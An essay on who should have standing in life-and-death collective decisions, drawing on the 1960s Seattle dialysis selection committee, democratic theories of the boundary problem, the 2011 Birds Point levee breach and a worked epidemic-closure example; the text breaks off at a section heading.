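# Whose values should govern collective decisions in a crisis, and who counts as "we"

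## What it means to ask whose values count

When there is too little of something people need to stay alive, somebody has to decide who goes without. That decision rests on somebody's values, their views about what matters and who should have priority. Doctors, philosophers, courts and governments have argued for decades over whose values those should be. The question comes up with hospital beds, organs and vaccines, and with the risks that a government lets people run in an epidemic. These all involve life-and-death trade-offs, in which saving or protecting some people means more deaths or greater risk for others, or some other large loss. One of the first to become a public controversy was a choice among kidney patients in Seattle in the early 1960s. It is still a useful example because the people who made the choice talked openly about how they did it.

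### The Seattle committee

Dialysis uses a machine to clean the blood when the kidneys have failed. Until 1960 each session destroyed an artery and a vein, so doctors could use the machine only for patients whose kidneys would soon recover. Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, devised a U-shaped Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm, and people with no kidney function could live for years. According to Northwest Kidney Centers' *Our History*, the Seattle treatment center opened on January 9, 1962, with three beds and room for at most nine patients. In *Life* magazine, the journalist Shana Alexander (1962) put American deaths from end-stage kidney disease at about 100,000 a year. Perhaps one in 50 of those patients was medically suitable for dialysis, and treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient.

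Scribner's colleagues did not want to choose among the suitable ones alone. They proposed two screens, a board of physicians followed by a committee of citizens, and the county medical society appointed the members. The citizens were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon, all unpaid and anonymous. (Ross (2012), in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America*, lists nurses as well, but Alexander spoke to all seven members while they were serving.)

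The doctors advised the committee to turn away anyone over 45, because older patients tend to develop other complications, and to turn away children, because the treatment might terrify them and the diet might stunt their growth. They also gave a non-medical reason for excluding children, which was that accepting them would mean rejecting parents. The committee then had to decide how wide an area to accept patients from. One member asked wryly whether to begin with the universe, the solar system or the earth. They settled on residents of Washington state because state taxes had paid for the research. By Alexander's account, these rules raised each remaining candidate's odds from one in 50 to about one in four, so much of the selection took place before the committee compared individual candidates.

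The members listed what they would weigh in comparing candidates: age, sex, marital status, dependents, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance, future potential and references. Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories, so the account is decent evidence of their reasons but weaker evidence of their words. Five candidates were competing for two places. The housewife on the committee pointed out that a chemist and an accountant had the best education. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010) summarizes the banker's reply: these two had provided for their families and would leave no burden behind if they died. The surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign of character. The labor leader thought a widow with three children would remarry more easily than one with six. After an hour and a half, they chose the businessman, who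 had three children, and an aircraft worker who had six.

The best-known attack on this process came from David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier in a *UCLA Law Review* article, which Sanford dates to 1967 and the medical magazine Proto (2020) to 1968. They called the process an "ethical muddle" that measured people by a "middle-class suburban value system." They argued that unconventional people would do badly under it: "The Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys." Thoreau, the nineteenth-century writer, lived alone in a cabin for two years and never married. The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Seattle God Committee* (2011), likewise described the preferred candidate as a hard worker who went to church and joined groups.

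The Thoreau line combines two complaints that call for different remedies. One is that the committee's seven respectable citizens held narrow values, and a more varied committee might help with that. The other is that they ranked people against each other with no rule fixed in advance, which a more varied committee would still do, only with different prejudices. Sanders and Dukeminier seem to have cared most about the second. Sanford reports that they thought wide discretion was perhaps justified while dialysis was experimental. After that, they argued, justice required an open and fair procedure, and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection might require an impersonal one. They held that any of the alternatives they had considered was better than judging social worth case by case, though they did not claim to know the best criterion.

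### Interests, values and the power to decide

The committee answered three questions at once: whose interests the decision takes into account, whose values determine how much weight each interest gets, and who makes the decision. A person's interests are what is good or bad for that person, whether or not they have any say in the decision.

Many people had interests at stake in Seattle. The patients could die, their families could lose a parent or an income, and taxpayers might have to support the survivors. Future patients also had a stake. The labor leader wanted men who would not give up, because Seattle was a trial for other cities and a patient who failed would have taken a place someone else could have used. Only the seven committee members and, through the rules on age, the doctors weighed these interests by their own values. The power to decide was also divided, with the physicians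 controlling who reached the committee and the medical society controlling who sat on it. Money had an influence too, since the center expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years, according to a 1965 television documentary that Sanford describes.

A person can count in the first way and in neither of the others. Children are the clearest example. Having children could decide the matter in a candidate's favor, and the minister leaned toward candidates with younger ones, reasoning that an older child had already had a parent for longer. No child helped decide whether that reasoning was right. Foreigners are often in the same position. The banker grumbled to Alexander that the country sent billions of dollars overseas. The recipients' needs were presumably one reason for the spending, but the recipients had no vote in the Congress that approved it. People not yet born cannot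 vote, however heavily a decision weighs their welfare. Some people do not count even in the first way. The residency rule excluded the committee's first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighboring state, before anyone had considered her interests.

The people who set the weights can also be different from those who decide the cases. In South Africa's Western Cape, public hospitals cannot offer dialysis to everyone who needs it. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* reports that a group including laypeople, kidney patients, lawyers and ethicists helped draft the priority rules, which the provincial health department adopted. According to *Disparities in dialysis allocation*, the committee that judged individual patients at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town between 2008 and 2012 was made up of staff, including the referring doctor, kidney specialists,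 nurses, a social worker and the medical manager. Under such an arrangement, a patient who is refused may object to the rule or to its application and would need to take each complaint to different people, whereas Seattle's patients had no way to tell the rule from its application.

Physicians who choose patients on their own still make value judgments. At the Royal Free Hospital in London, Stanley Shaldon ran an early dialysis program without a citizens' committee. *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, reports that he later thought the people best suited to long-term treatment had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and a sufficient income. How he chose his first patients is unknown, but these criteria resemble the ones used in Seattle. Laypeople do not always judge by social worth. A 1969 investigation excerpted in *Patients selected for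 dialysis* reports that a lay advisory committee at the Los Angeles County hospital recommended choosing at random among patients who had shown that they could keep appointments. The Seattle and Los Angeles committees faced much the same task but produced opposite rules, which suggests that the choice of citizens mattered a good deal.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Three terms describe how people's values find their way into a decision.

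- Standing means being among those whose values count in the decision. In Seattle the seven appointed members had it, and the patients did not.
- Measurement is the way of finding out what those people's values are, such as a vote, a survey, a discussion or observed choices. In Seattle it was a private discussion, and nobody asked the rest of the city.
- Aggregation is the rule that turns many people's values into one decision. In Seattle the members argued over a slate of candidates and voted.

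Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, has argued that somebody must decide who has standing, meaning whose values count, before any views are collected. A group cannot decide this by voting, because a vote requires the group to already have members. Philosophers call this difficulty the boundary problem.

The medical society picked people who would be, in Alexander's phrase, "a microcosm of society-at-large." This assumed that seven people had the standing to decide for a city and that their views would resemble the city's, but nobody appears to have checked the resemblance. Scribner (2002) later wrote that the members had decided on social and community values "that they shared," but the members' own words make this hard to accept. They agreed more readily on whom to choose than on why. The lawyer believed that a man's contribution to society should decide, but admitted that the needs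 of a woman with six children might weigh more with him than a great symphony. The labor leader said that a man's job, education and wealth meant nothing to him, but that having some religion did.

Giving the patients a say would have brought in the people with the most at stake, but it would not have removed judgments about who deserves to live. Interviewers for a British research program asked kidney patients who should have priority for a transplant, and *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation* quotes some of the answers. One man favored young people and people with families. Another said that very overweight patients had arguably brought the illness on themselves. A third wanted extra credit for people who had been registered donors for years.

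A lottery expresses the value that each person has an equal claim whatever else is true of them, even though it can look like a way around the problem of whose values count. The Seattle committee seriously discussed drawing straws at its first meeting, and the surgeon was nearly ready to vote for it. Others have rejected lotteries on principle. Sanders and Dukeminier looked at the old murder trials of shipwreck survivors who had killed some of their group so that the rest could live. American courts and commentators suggested that drawing lots might be fair. According to Sanford's summary, the English courts rejected the idea and held that all should die or be rescued together.

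### Triage and the choice of what to count

Triage means deciding who gets treatment first, or at all, when there is not enough care for everyone. It depends on values, even though it sounds technical. Scribner compared his committee to medical officers doing triage in war, who, as he put it, work from the need to return wounded soldiers to battle. Somebody chose that purpose, and a hospital in peacetime would choose a different one.

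Most modern proposals try to avoid judging people's worth by counting something instead, usually lives saved or life-years saved, which are the total years the survivors can expect to live. The two counts often agree, but they can conflict. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator available for four weeks. It can save two 75-year-olds, who need it for two weeks each and could expect to live ten more years apiece, or one 25-year-old, who needs it for all four weeks and could expect to live 55 more. Counting lives favors the two older patients, while counting life-years favors the younger one, 55 to 20.

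Medicine can supply every number in that example but can't settle which total matters. Someone who thinks each person has the same claim to rescue will count lives, while someone who thinks death at 25 takes more away than a later death will count years. Anyone who counts years must accept that the method also gives less weight to people whose life expectancy is lower because of poverty or disability. A common refinement, the quality-adjusted life-year, multiplies each year by a score for the person's expected health, which adds another judgment. Ross, who favors it for dialysis, cites an estimate that an additional quality-adjusted year for the sickest patients cost $488,000 on average. He defends the measure as standardized and fair but concedes that putting a price on life is a value judgment. That concession seems right, and it also applies to counting lives or unadjusted years.

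Sanford describes a 2009 draft on ventilators in an influenza pandemic, in which an ethics subcommittee advising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention considered these options. With the uproar over Seattle in mind, the subcommittee ruled out judging a person's overall worth to society. It called priority for essential health workers highly controversial, because justifying it requires good evidence that it would save more lives in the end. Besides lives and life-years, it considered giving each person an equal chance to live through the stages of life, which favors the young for a different reason than counting life-years does. It ended by suggesting a combination of several principles. That may well be sensible, but someone still has to decide how much weight each principle gets, and that decision depends on their values.

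### What a crisis adds

Seattle's dialysis shortage developed slowly, and money eventually ended it. The committee stopped choosing patients in 1971, when state funds, insurance and donations could cover every medically eligible person referred to the center. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance program, to most people with permanent kidney failure. By 2007, Sanford notes, the program had 437,000 patients and cost $23.9 billion a year. Savage and Browne observe in *Dialysis Rationing and the Just Allocation of Resources* that the government had solved the problem of access but avoided the question of how to allocate resources justly. In a sudden crisis, that solution is mostly unavailable. Sanford quotes a 2009 estimate that a pandemic on the scale of 1918 would require four times as many intensive care beds as the United States had, and twice as many ventilators.

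Doctors in a crisis also have much less time. The Seattle members spent six months on their bylaws. In a discussion of Covid-19, *What if some patients are more “important” than others?* points out that a doctor with one ventilator and two failing patients has hours, sometimes minutes, although it adds that digital technology might now make quick consultation possible. If nobody has settled the values beforehand, whoever is on shift must choose them. The Atlantic's *The Committee on Life and Death* (2021) reported that this had happened during the pandemic, when doctors without clear ethical guidelines made life-and-death decisions on the spot.

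No one can undo the results, either. The state official in Seattle admitted that the committee had been deciding almost by intuition, on too little information, and by late 1962 it had agreed to hire investigators. The committee had learned from experience, but too late for the patients it had already passed over. The surgeon told Alexander that he sometimes heard secondhand when one of them had died.

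Finally, a crisis exposes people to unequal risks. In an epidemic, nurses, bus drivers and families in crowded housing are more likely to be infected than most of the officials who write the rules. Treating all patients alike once they reach the hospital does nothing about that difference. The risk of being refused treatment in Seattle was also unequal. One of the five candidates at the meeting Alexander reconstructed was a mother of two from Walla Walla, across the state. She lived too far away to commute for treatment, her husband had no money to move the family, and the banker proposed ruling her out first.

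## Who belongs to the "we": principles for drawing the boundary

Nobody had elected the medical society that appointed Seattle's committee. An election would first have required someone to decide who could vote: the residents of the city, the county, the state, or every place whose patients might apply. That decision could also be put to a vote, but each such vote would need its own list of voters, so someone would eventually have to set a list without a vote.

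The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question of who makes up "the people," as Song (2012) recounts in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*. In 1983 Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem and concluded that democratic theory could not solve it, because any vote on who belongs to the people requires an earlier decision about who may vote, and so on in a regress.

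The choice of who votes can also determine the result. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of a settlement for Northern Ireland, which could be put to voters in Northern Ireland, in the whole United Kingdom, or in the Irish Republic as well. Even if an old-style unionist and an Irish nationalist were both dedicated democrats, the nationalist would see a United Kingdom referendum as a kind of gerrymandering.

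One response, proposed by the economist Joseph Schumpeter in the 1940s, is to let every society define its own people however it likes. Dahl thought this led to absurdities. Britain at the end of the eighteenth century, where one adult in twenty could vote, would arguably count as a democracy, and excluding black citizens would not make the American South any less democratic. If those exclusions were undemocratic, democracy involves values beyond the procedure of voting. Most answers since then have started from the hope that those values might help to draw the boundary.

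### Everyone with something at stake

Arrhenius imagines that the US government wants to resume atmospheric nuclear tests. Testing over the Nevada desert would kill and injure Americans, while testing near the southern border would send the fallout to Mexicans. In a referendum, American voters choose the border by a huge majority. The vote seems outrageous, and the all-affected principle explains why. Under this principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, and the Mexicans had none. Nothing would be wrong with the vote if only a country's residents counted. Dahl called the all-affected principle very likely the best general principle of inclusion that anyone would find, and he was reluctant to dismiss the idea that Latin Americans should vote in US elections.

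The principle is hard to apply because who is affected by a decision can depend on its outcome. Suppose a town votes on whether to build an incinerator in the north or the south. If only the people actually affected may vote, the voters are northerners if the north is chosen and southerners if the south is, so nobody can draw up the electoral roll until the votes are counted. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out this circularity in 2007 and proposed counting everyone who might possibly be affected. Which questions reach the ballot also depends on who is deciding, so the roll has to include anyone whom any possible outcome of any possible question might affect. Goodin accepted that this means including virtually everyone in the world in every decision. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that his reading is the only coherent one, but argues that the principle then cannot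 distinguish one decision-making group from another, which is what people wanted it for.

Arrhenius partly defends the all-affected principle by arguing that it can be a sound ideal even if nobody could run an election by it, just as a person can aim to maximize happiness without calculating the effect of every act. Officials could use the principle to judge which of the available arrangements comes closest to it. This answers the objection that the principle is impractical, but having an interest in a decision often gives a person no right to help make it. Robert Nozick gave the example of marriage, where rejected suitors may be miserable but have no right to a vote. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, adds the examples of job applicants and the employees of firms bidding for a government contract, who can usually demand only that whoever decides give their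 interests proper consideration.

Defenders can reply that the principle applies only within the limits of people's rights, such as the right to choose a spouse. They can also ask for something weaker than a vote. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) attribute the principle's appeal to the simple idea that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Miller objects that a job candidate who presents her credentials also "influences" the committee, but nobody would call that taking part in the decision.

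### Everyone under the same power

The all-subjected principle is based on what a decision forces people to do. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) gives the most thorough argument for a version based on coercion. It argues that a person's life is her own only if she is not under someone else's will. Coercion always puts her under someone else's will, even when it leaves her plenty of good options, so anyone who uses it owes her a justification. A liberal may require only that the rules could be justified to her in principle, but a democrat must also let her take part in the process that actually justifies them.

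Abizadeh then applies this to borders. A state that polices its border coerces the foreigners it keeps out, with guards, dogs and detention, as well as the citizens inside. It therefore owes both groups a say in how it controls entry. Drawing the boundary of membership also exercises power over the people left out, so a closed group cannot justify its own boundary to everyone under that power. He concludes that the demos, the people entitled to rule themselves, has no boundary in principle. This avoids the regress, because no list of members has to come before the justification. The drawback is that democracy would then need worldwide institutions to approve national borders or delegate control over them, and he acknowledges that none exist.

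Miller prefers this principle to the all-affected one for deciding who may vote, but he reads it more narrowly. American law threatens to punish certain crimes wherever people commit them, yet most foreigners never think about it. For Miller, subjection creates a claim to a vote only when it shapes a person's life. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* likewise limits the claim to people whom a state coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. Even then, the principle presupposes that someone has already settled which territory and which subjects the decision-makers control. It can also miss people who suffer serious harm, such as the Mexicans under the fallout, who received no command from the US government. Perhaps for such reasons, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle works best as part of the all-affected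 principle, which has to supplement it anyway.

### People who already share a political life

Song and Miller think both principles neglect what a group needs to govern itself. Members need equal political rights and a roughly equal chance of influence. They also need solidarity, which Song describes as mutual concern, meaning that people give one another's interests some weight for their own sake. Without it, the losers in a vote have little reason to accept the result, and the better-off have little reason to pay for anyone else's medical care.

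A different electorate for every decision would make this nearly impossible. Strangers would assemble for one vote and then disperse, and much of their argument would be about who should be included. Representatives would not know in advance whom they had to answer to. Miller adds that the minority usually loses outright in a single vote, but in a stable group that makes many decisions, most people can expect to be on the winning side fairly often. Song concludes that the territorial state should set the boundary. Miller has elsewhere defended shared nationality as a source of solidarity, but his case here rests on equality and solidarity more generally. It would allow new boundaries where the existing ones enclose people who cannot live together as equals.

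He also separates three matters that people in the debate tend to conflate: who takes part, where the decision applies, and which issues the group may decide. Oxford's city council can organize rubbish collection but not the health service, and nobody thinks this undemocratic. So when a group's decision harms outsiders, one possible remedy is to give them votes, and another is to move the decision to a body that already includes both sides.

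This approach fits how countries work, but its weakness is that existing borders don't match where harm falls. The Americans who sent the fallout to Mexico may have had strong solidarity with one another. Song would let the other principles adjust the boundary, for example to give resident foreigners the vote, but not replace it.

### More say for those with more to lose

Under a yes-or-no test of membership, someone who may lose a home counts the same as someone who may pay slightly more tax. In 2010 Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed distributing power in proportion to people's stakes in a decision. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a strict version, in which a vote's weight depends only on how much the decision affects the voter's interests. This makes Goodin's worldwide electorate less alarming, since most of the world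 would have almost no weight in most decisions. It also protects a small group with a lot to lose from a large group that hardly cares.

Song doubts that giving more say to people with more at stake narrows the "we" much in practice. US trade policy may affect the basic interests of many Latin Americans and only minor interests of many US citizens, in which case the Latin Americans should have the larger voice under this rule. I think the deeper difficulty is that somebody must measure the stakes and decide, for example, whether losing a family farm is worse than losing a rented flat. Brighouse and Fleurbaey rely on a theory of justice to answer such questions, so whoever chooses the theory exercises a good deal of power before anyone votes.

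### Doing without a single principle

Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, argues that the search for one principle is a mistake. She distinguishes between who should decide, how they should decide, and what the right decision is. The all-affected principle is more plausible as a guide to how people should decide than to who should, since decision-makers should generally consider the interests of everyone involved. But it has exceptions. For example, a hiring committee should not favor a candidate because he needs the job most. The all-subjected principle also has counterexamples. A burglar gets no say over the locked door that keeps him out, and a teacher does not need her pupils' votes to set an exam.

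In her view, democracy is a set of institutions that people have good reason to adopt in many circumstances, because those institutions tend to support values such as equality, stability and basic rights. On this view, we should ask which division of power would serve the relevant values, given what is feasible, rather than which boundary is the most democratic. For example, a university department might hire by a vote of all its members, by a small committee, or by a committee with outside experts, and the best choice may depend on how badly the members get along.

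Valentini tests this on her own reactions. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union or in the US presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more for her, but being excluded from the British vote seemed to her the greater wrong. She offers two reasons. Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, whereas the United States could not have run an election for the world. The referendum also threatened to change the terms on which those residents had moved to Britain. She grants that the second reason is disputable, since member states always had the right to leave.

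One person's sense of grievance is weak evidence, but the counterexamples to the single principles are strong and do not depend on it. Her account doesn't explain how to proceed when people rank the relevant values differently. A reason can be good or bad without anyone voting on it, so this isn't quite the same problem as the regress. But someone still has to weigh the values, and in an emergency that person may have only a few days.

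### The levee at Birds Point

In spring 2011 the worst flood in nearly a century reached Cairo, Illinois, near the point where the Ohio River joins the Mississippi. The Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway, about 130,000 acres of farmland between two levees, lay across the river in Missouri. Congress had authorized it in 1928 so that the US Army Corps of Engineers could save Cairo in a bad flood by blowing up the front levee and letting the river in. According to St. Louis Public Radio (2011), the floodway was a response to the flood of 1927, which killed more than 200 people and displaced more than half a million. The Corps had last used it in 1937.

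ProPublica's *How the Army Corps' Hesitation Nearly Destroyed a City* describes Cairo as an impoverished, majority-black city of 2,800 people. The State of Missouri's *Complaint* (2011) lists more than 90 homes, more than 200 residents and valuable crops in the floodway, while the Southeast Missourian, a local newspaper, reported about 50 families. Those who gained and those who lost were not divided by the state border. KRCU's *More Than $2.8B In Damages From 2011 Flood* (2013) says the breach also helped protect places in Kentucky and Tennessee and two Missouri towns, Commerce and Caruthersville. Cairo's mayor ordered an evacuation, and families were leaving the floodway too, so the choice was mostly about homes and livelihoods, though a sudden levee failure could have killed anyone who stayed.

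Under a 1986 plan, only the president of the Mississippi River Commission, who in 2011 was Major General Michael Walsh, could give the order. Missouri's attorney general, Chris Koster, sued to stop him. In the complaint, Koster described the floodway as land the federal government "has decided to sacrifice to flooding" for areas it considered more valuable. He argued that the water would carry farm chemicals into the state's rivers and that the Corps had never explained why it protected some land over other land. He also said that the Corps had not updated the plan in 25 years and had not secured the right to flood all of the private property. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum and Order* (2011) records that Illinois and Kentucky joined the case on the Corps' side.

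Judge Stephen Limbaugh Jr. heard more than five hours of testimony on April 28 and worked on his opinion into the early hours, according to the Southeast Missourian. He ruled against Missouri, as did a federal appeals court on April 30, the Northern Ag Network reported. Koster then turned to Justice Samuel Alito of the Supreme Court. LSU Law's *Blowing the Mississippi Levee* notes that the Supreme Court denied review. At 10:03 pm on May 2 the Corps set off the explosives, and the river near Cairo fell by nearly half a foot in the first hour, according to USGS's *New Madrid Floodway before and after breach*. Limbaugh's task was to decide which side the law supported, so his ruling left open who ought to have made the choice.

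The all-affected principle immediately runs into Goodin's circularity, because who is affected depends on the decision. Breaching the levee would destroy the homes of the floodway's residents, while leaving it intact might destroy those of people in Cairo. An electorate that includes everyone at risk under either outcome has about 14 Cairo residents for each floodway resident, before adding the other towns. If people vote to save their own homes, the majority will choose the breach. The result would probably be the same even if the vote were extended to taxpayers, grain buyers and eventually the whole world, which looks like a serious problem for the principle in theory, since most outsiders would prefer to flood fewer homes.

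The coercion principle is harder to apply. Abizadeh counts an act as coercive if it works on a person's body or physical surroundings and so takes away her options. By this definition, blowing up the levee coerced the floodway's residents. If the Corps had done nothing, the river would have flooded Cairo, but a flood does not coerce anyone. On this reading, only about 200 people get a say, and they would almost certainly refuse. A defender could answer that the law also coerces Cairo's residents, because it stops them from crossing the river and breaching the levee themselves. Or he could say that the relevant power is federal flood law, which applies to the whole country, so the electorate is national. I find the narrow reading hard to accept for any rescue, because it gives a say to people whose property the state destroys but not to people it fails to protect.

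Solidarity gives two answers, depending on whose solidarity counts. Missouri's governor, its lieutenant governor and a member of Congress from the area all pressed for the levee to stay, while Illinois's attorney general opposed Koster at every stage. Each state had a working democracy and a sense of common membership, and each would probably have voted to protect its own side of the river. Miller advises moving the decision to a body that includes both sides, which here would be the United States as a whole, the kind of state Song also has in mind. Congress had approved the floodway, so a national electorate would probably have accepted the breach. But Miller's assurance that losers will win on other occasions offers the floodway's residents little comfort, because the site is fixed and they lose each time the Corps uses it.

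Proportional stakes can be roughly quantified. Suppose every home matters equally to the person living in it. A floodway resident, who is certain to lose her home if the levee is breached, has a vote with a weight of 1. A Cairo resident, who has a probability *p* of losing his home if the levee stands, has a vote with a weight of *p*. The floodway then has 200 votes and Cairo has 2,800 × *p*, so the two sides are equal when *p* is 1/14, or about 7 percent, and a higher *p* favors the breach. If voters are self-interested, this gives the same answer as adding up the expected losses. The calculation leaves out the farms and the other towns, and it depends on measuring stakes in homes. If officials measured them in dollars, voting power would shift from the residents of a poor city to the owners of 130,000 acres.

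Valentini's approach includes facts that the other tests leave out. No one could have organized a fair vote while the river was rising. Congress had set the terms 83 years earlier, so Cairo had reason to rely on them, and most people who settled in the floodway later could have known the risk. People whose land the Corps had never secured the right to flood had a much better complaint. These considerations support something close to the actual arrangement, in which elected representatives make the rule in advance and an official applies it, plus compensation and a hearing for the people who lose. The official may still apply the rule badly. ProPublica's investigation, republished by Truthdig, reports that Walsh missed several chances to act sooner, against his advisers' views, and that the delay caused millions of dollars in unnecessary damage around Cairo.

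In this case, every electorate that included both banks would probably have chosen the breach, and the ones that would have refused it all excluded Cairo. That agreement depends on one bank having far more people at risk than the other. If each side had 1,000 residents, a headcount of the people at risk would settle very little, and the choice between counting people and weighing their stakes could decide who lost their homes.

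### People who cannot take part

The counts of 2,800 and 200 residents include children, who could not have voted in an ordinary election. Dahl's version of the all-subjected principle covered only adults. Arrhenius treats the ability to take part as a separate boundary problem and mentions proxies, people who speak or vote for those who cannot. In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny proposed that parents cast votes for their children. This would give families and their children's interests more weight, but a parent in the floodway would presumably vote the same way twice, based on the parent's own values.

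People not yet born are harder to represent because nobody can consult them or know how many there will be. On Goodin's reading they belong in almost every electorate, and they could easily outnumber the living. Weighting votes by stakes might then leave the living with very little power over their own affairs. Miller's distinction between a vote and proper consideration seems more useful here. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes the political theorist David Held's tests of how many people a problem affects and how severely, and officials can estimate both without consulting anyone. Some governments have appointed someone to argue for future people. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who advises public bodies but cannot overrule them. Such a proxy can argue from what later people will probably need, such as dry land and clean water, but has to rely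 on his or her own values to judge what they will think is worth sacrificing for it.

The residents of 2011 were still future people when Congress approved the floodway in 1928. Cairo was then a busy river town of more than 15,000, and more people lived in the floodway than would later. The rule stayed in place after the balance of interests behind it had changed. The 1986 plan did require an annual review, but by the Corps' own staff in Memphis. A regular public review would have let the people then living on both banks argue about the plan in a dry year.

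## Society as a whole or groups within it: the arguments

At Birds Point, Missouri and Illinois would probably each have voted to protect their own side of the river. Most societies have divisions like this one, by place, age, occupation or health. So even people who agree on who belongs to a society can disagree about whether all its members should make a life-and-death trade-off together or each group should decide for itself. We rarely have all the numbers needed to compare these two approaches in a real case, so it helps to start with an invented one.

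### An invented epidemic

Imagine an epidemic in a town of 100,000 people, of whom 20,000 are old and 80,000 are younger. If everything stays open, an old person has a 2 percent risk of dying and a younger person 0.02 percent. Closing schools, shops and workplaces for a few months would cut those risks to 0.5 percent and 0.005 percent, but it would cost each old person 500 euros and each younger person, who is more likely to lose wages, 2,000 euros. Suppose that everyone values averting a death at 3 million euros and votes for whatever is best for themselves.

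For an old person, closure lowers the risk of death by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth 45,000 euros (0.015 × 3 million) and costs 500. For a younger person, it lowers the risk by 0.015 percentage points, which is worth 450 euros and costs 2,000. All the old people vote to close, all the younger ones vote to stay open, and the town stays open by 80 percent to 20. Closure would have averted 300 deaths among the old and 12 among the young. At the town's own value of 3 million euros per death averted, that is worth 936 million euros, and closure would have cost 170 million. The vote did not measure how much each person stood to lose, which was a net 44,500 euros for an old person if the town stayed open and 1,550 euros for a younger person if it closed.

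The figure of 936 million depends on treating every death as equally bad. If the town instead values each life-year at 75,000 euros, and a younger person has 40 years left, preventing a younger person's death is still worth 3 million euros. Preventing an older person's death is worth 600,000 euros if they have eight years left, and 375,000 if they have five.

| How the invented town values deaths averted | Benefit of closure (million euros) | Cost (million euros) | Better policy |
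|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million euros per death | 936 | 170 | Close |
| 75,000 euros per life-year, old have 8 years left | 216 | 170 | Close |
| 75,000 euros per life-year, old have 5 years left | 148.5 | 170 | Stay open |

The answer changes when the old have just under six years left, but everyone still votes the same way, because even with five years left an old person gets 5,625 euros' worth of safety for 500 euros, and the younger people's sums are the same in every row. The 80 percent majority is therefore right in the last row only by luck.

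### When infection crosses between groups

The two groups could each decide for themselves, with the old staying at home and everyone else carrying on. If infection never passed between them, this would be the best result available, because the old would get all their protection for 10 million euros and the young would pay nothing. But old people need carers, doctors and shop assistants, and many live with younger relatives. If staying home while the others carry on gives them only half the protection, so that their risk falls to 1.25 percent, 150 old people die who would have lived if the whole town had closed. At 3 million euros each, those deaths represent a loss of 450 million. The younger group gains 124 million by staying open (160 million in costs avoided, less 36 million for 12 deaths of its own).

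Letting each group decide separately fails here because the younger group has no reason to include the 450 million in its calculations, and the old have no vote on what the younger group does. Deciding for themselves gives the old control over their own behavior, but they need some control over other people's.

How much this matters depends again on how the town values deaths. At 3 million euros per death, closing the whole town is better than closing only the old part once more than about 14 percent of the old people's protection depends on the young. If the town counts life-years instead and the old have eight years left, the threshold rises to about 69 percent. If they have five years left, closing the young part to protect the old is never worth it. Spillovers are therefore a good reason for everyone to decide together, but a town that has counted all the effects might still ask only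 the old to stay home.

England tried something like this in 2020, when the government advised about 2.25 million people with serious health conditions to avoid nearly all face-to-face contact, a policy known as shielding. Filipe, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of shielding on COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths during 2020*, fitted a model of the epidemic to the records of 24 million patients and a survey of social contacts. They ran it again as if the vulnerable group had met as many people as others their age. They estimate that by December 1 shielding had averted about 2,800 deaths in the shielded group, or 23 percent, and about 4,500 in the whole population, since people who avoided infection did not pass it on.

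So about three-quarters of the deaths that the model predicts for this group without shielding still happened, even though the rest of the population was also under lockdown for part of the time. The estimate is rough, because the model's central figure for all Covid-19 deaths was about a third below the recorded number and the results were sensitive to how many people the shielded group met. But it is consistent with evidence on how infection reached vulnerable people. *Relation of severe COVID-19 in Scotland to transmission-related factors and risk conditions* found that, among those eligible for shielding, severe illness was associated with the number of adults in the household and with recent hospital visits. Few sick people can stop living with other adults or going to hospital.

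The same problem arises between places. Zhao, Holtz and Aral (2021), in *Interdependent program evaluation*, estimated that an American state's own closure reduced movement within it by 3 to 4 percent, while closures in all the other states reduced that movement by a further 8 to 14 percent. Travel from closed places to open ones rose. *Does high COVID-19 spread impact neighbouring countries?* attributes 26 to 35 percent of the first year's cases in five border counties of the Republic of Ireland to weaker control of the virus in Northern Ireland. This estimate comes from comparing regions, so other differences between them may account for part of it.

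Governments can make their own residents worse off by deciding separately. Lampert (2022), in *Decentralized governance may lead to higher infection levels*, modeled two countries that alternate between strict and light quarantine. In the basic version, infections grow by 7 percent a day under light rules and, after a two-week delay, fall by 5 percent a day under strict ones. People travel between the countries only when both have light rules. Each government wants to minimize its own residents' time under strict quarantine.

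If people travel often, each government lifts its quarantine too early. It ignores the infections that its travelers cause abroad, and it gains less from waiting because imported cases soon push its own numbers up again. Both countries then have to return to strict rules sooner, and their residents spend more time under those rules than if one government had decided for both. Below a certain level of travel, separate decisions are as good as joint ones. The governments in the model cannot negotiate, and Lampert notes that real governments might agree on something better.

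Negotiation would be harder in the invented town, since its younger residents do lose by closing. The old could compensate them by paying 6,200 euros each, which would be a bargain if avoiding a death is worth 3 million euros. But some old people couldn't afford it, and it seems wrong to charge people for not being exposed to a deadly infection.

### Local knowledge and shared hospitals

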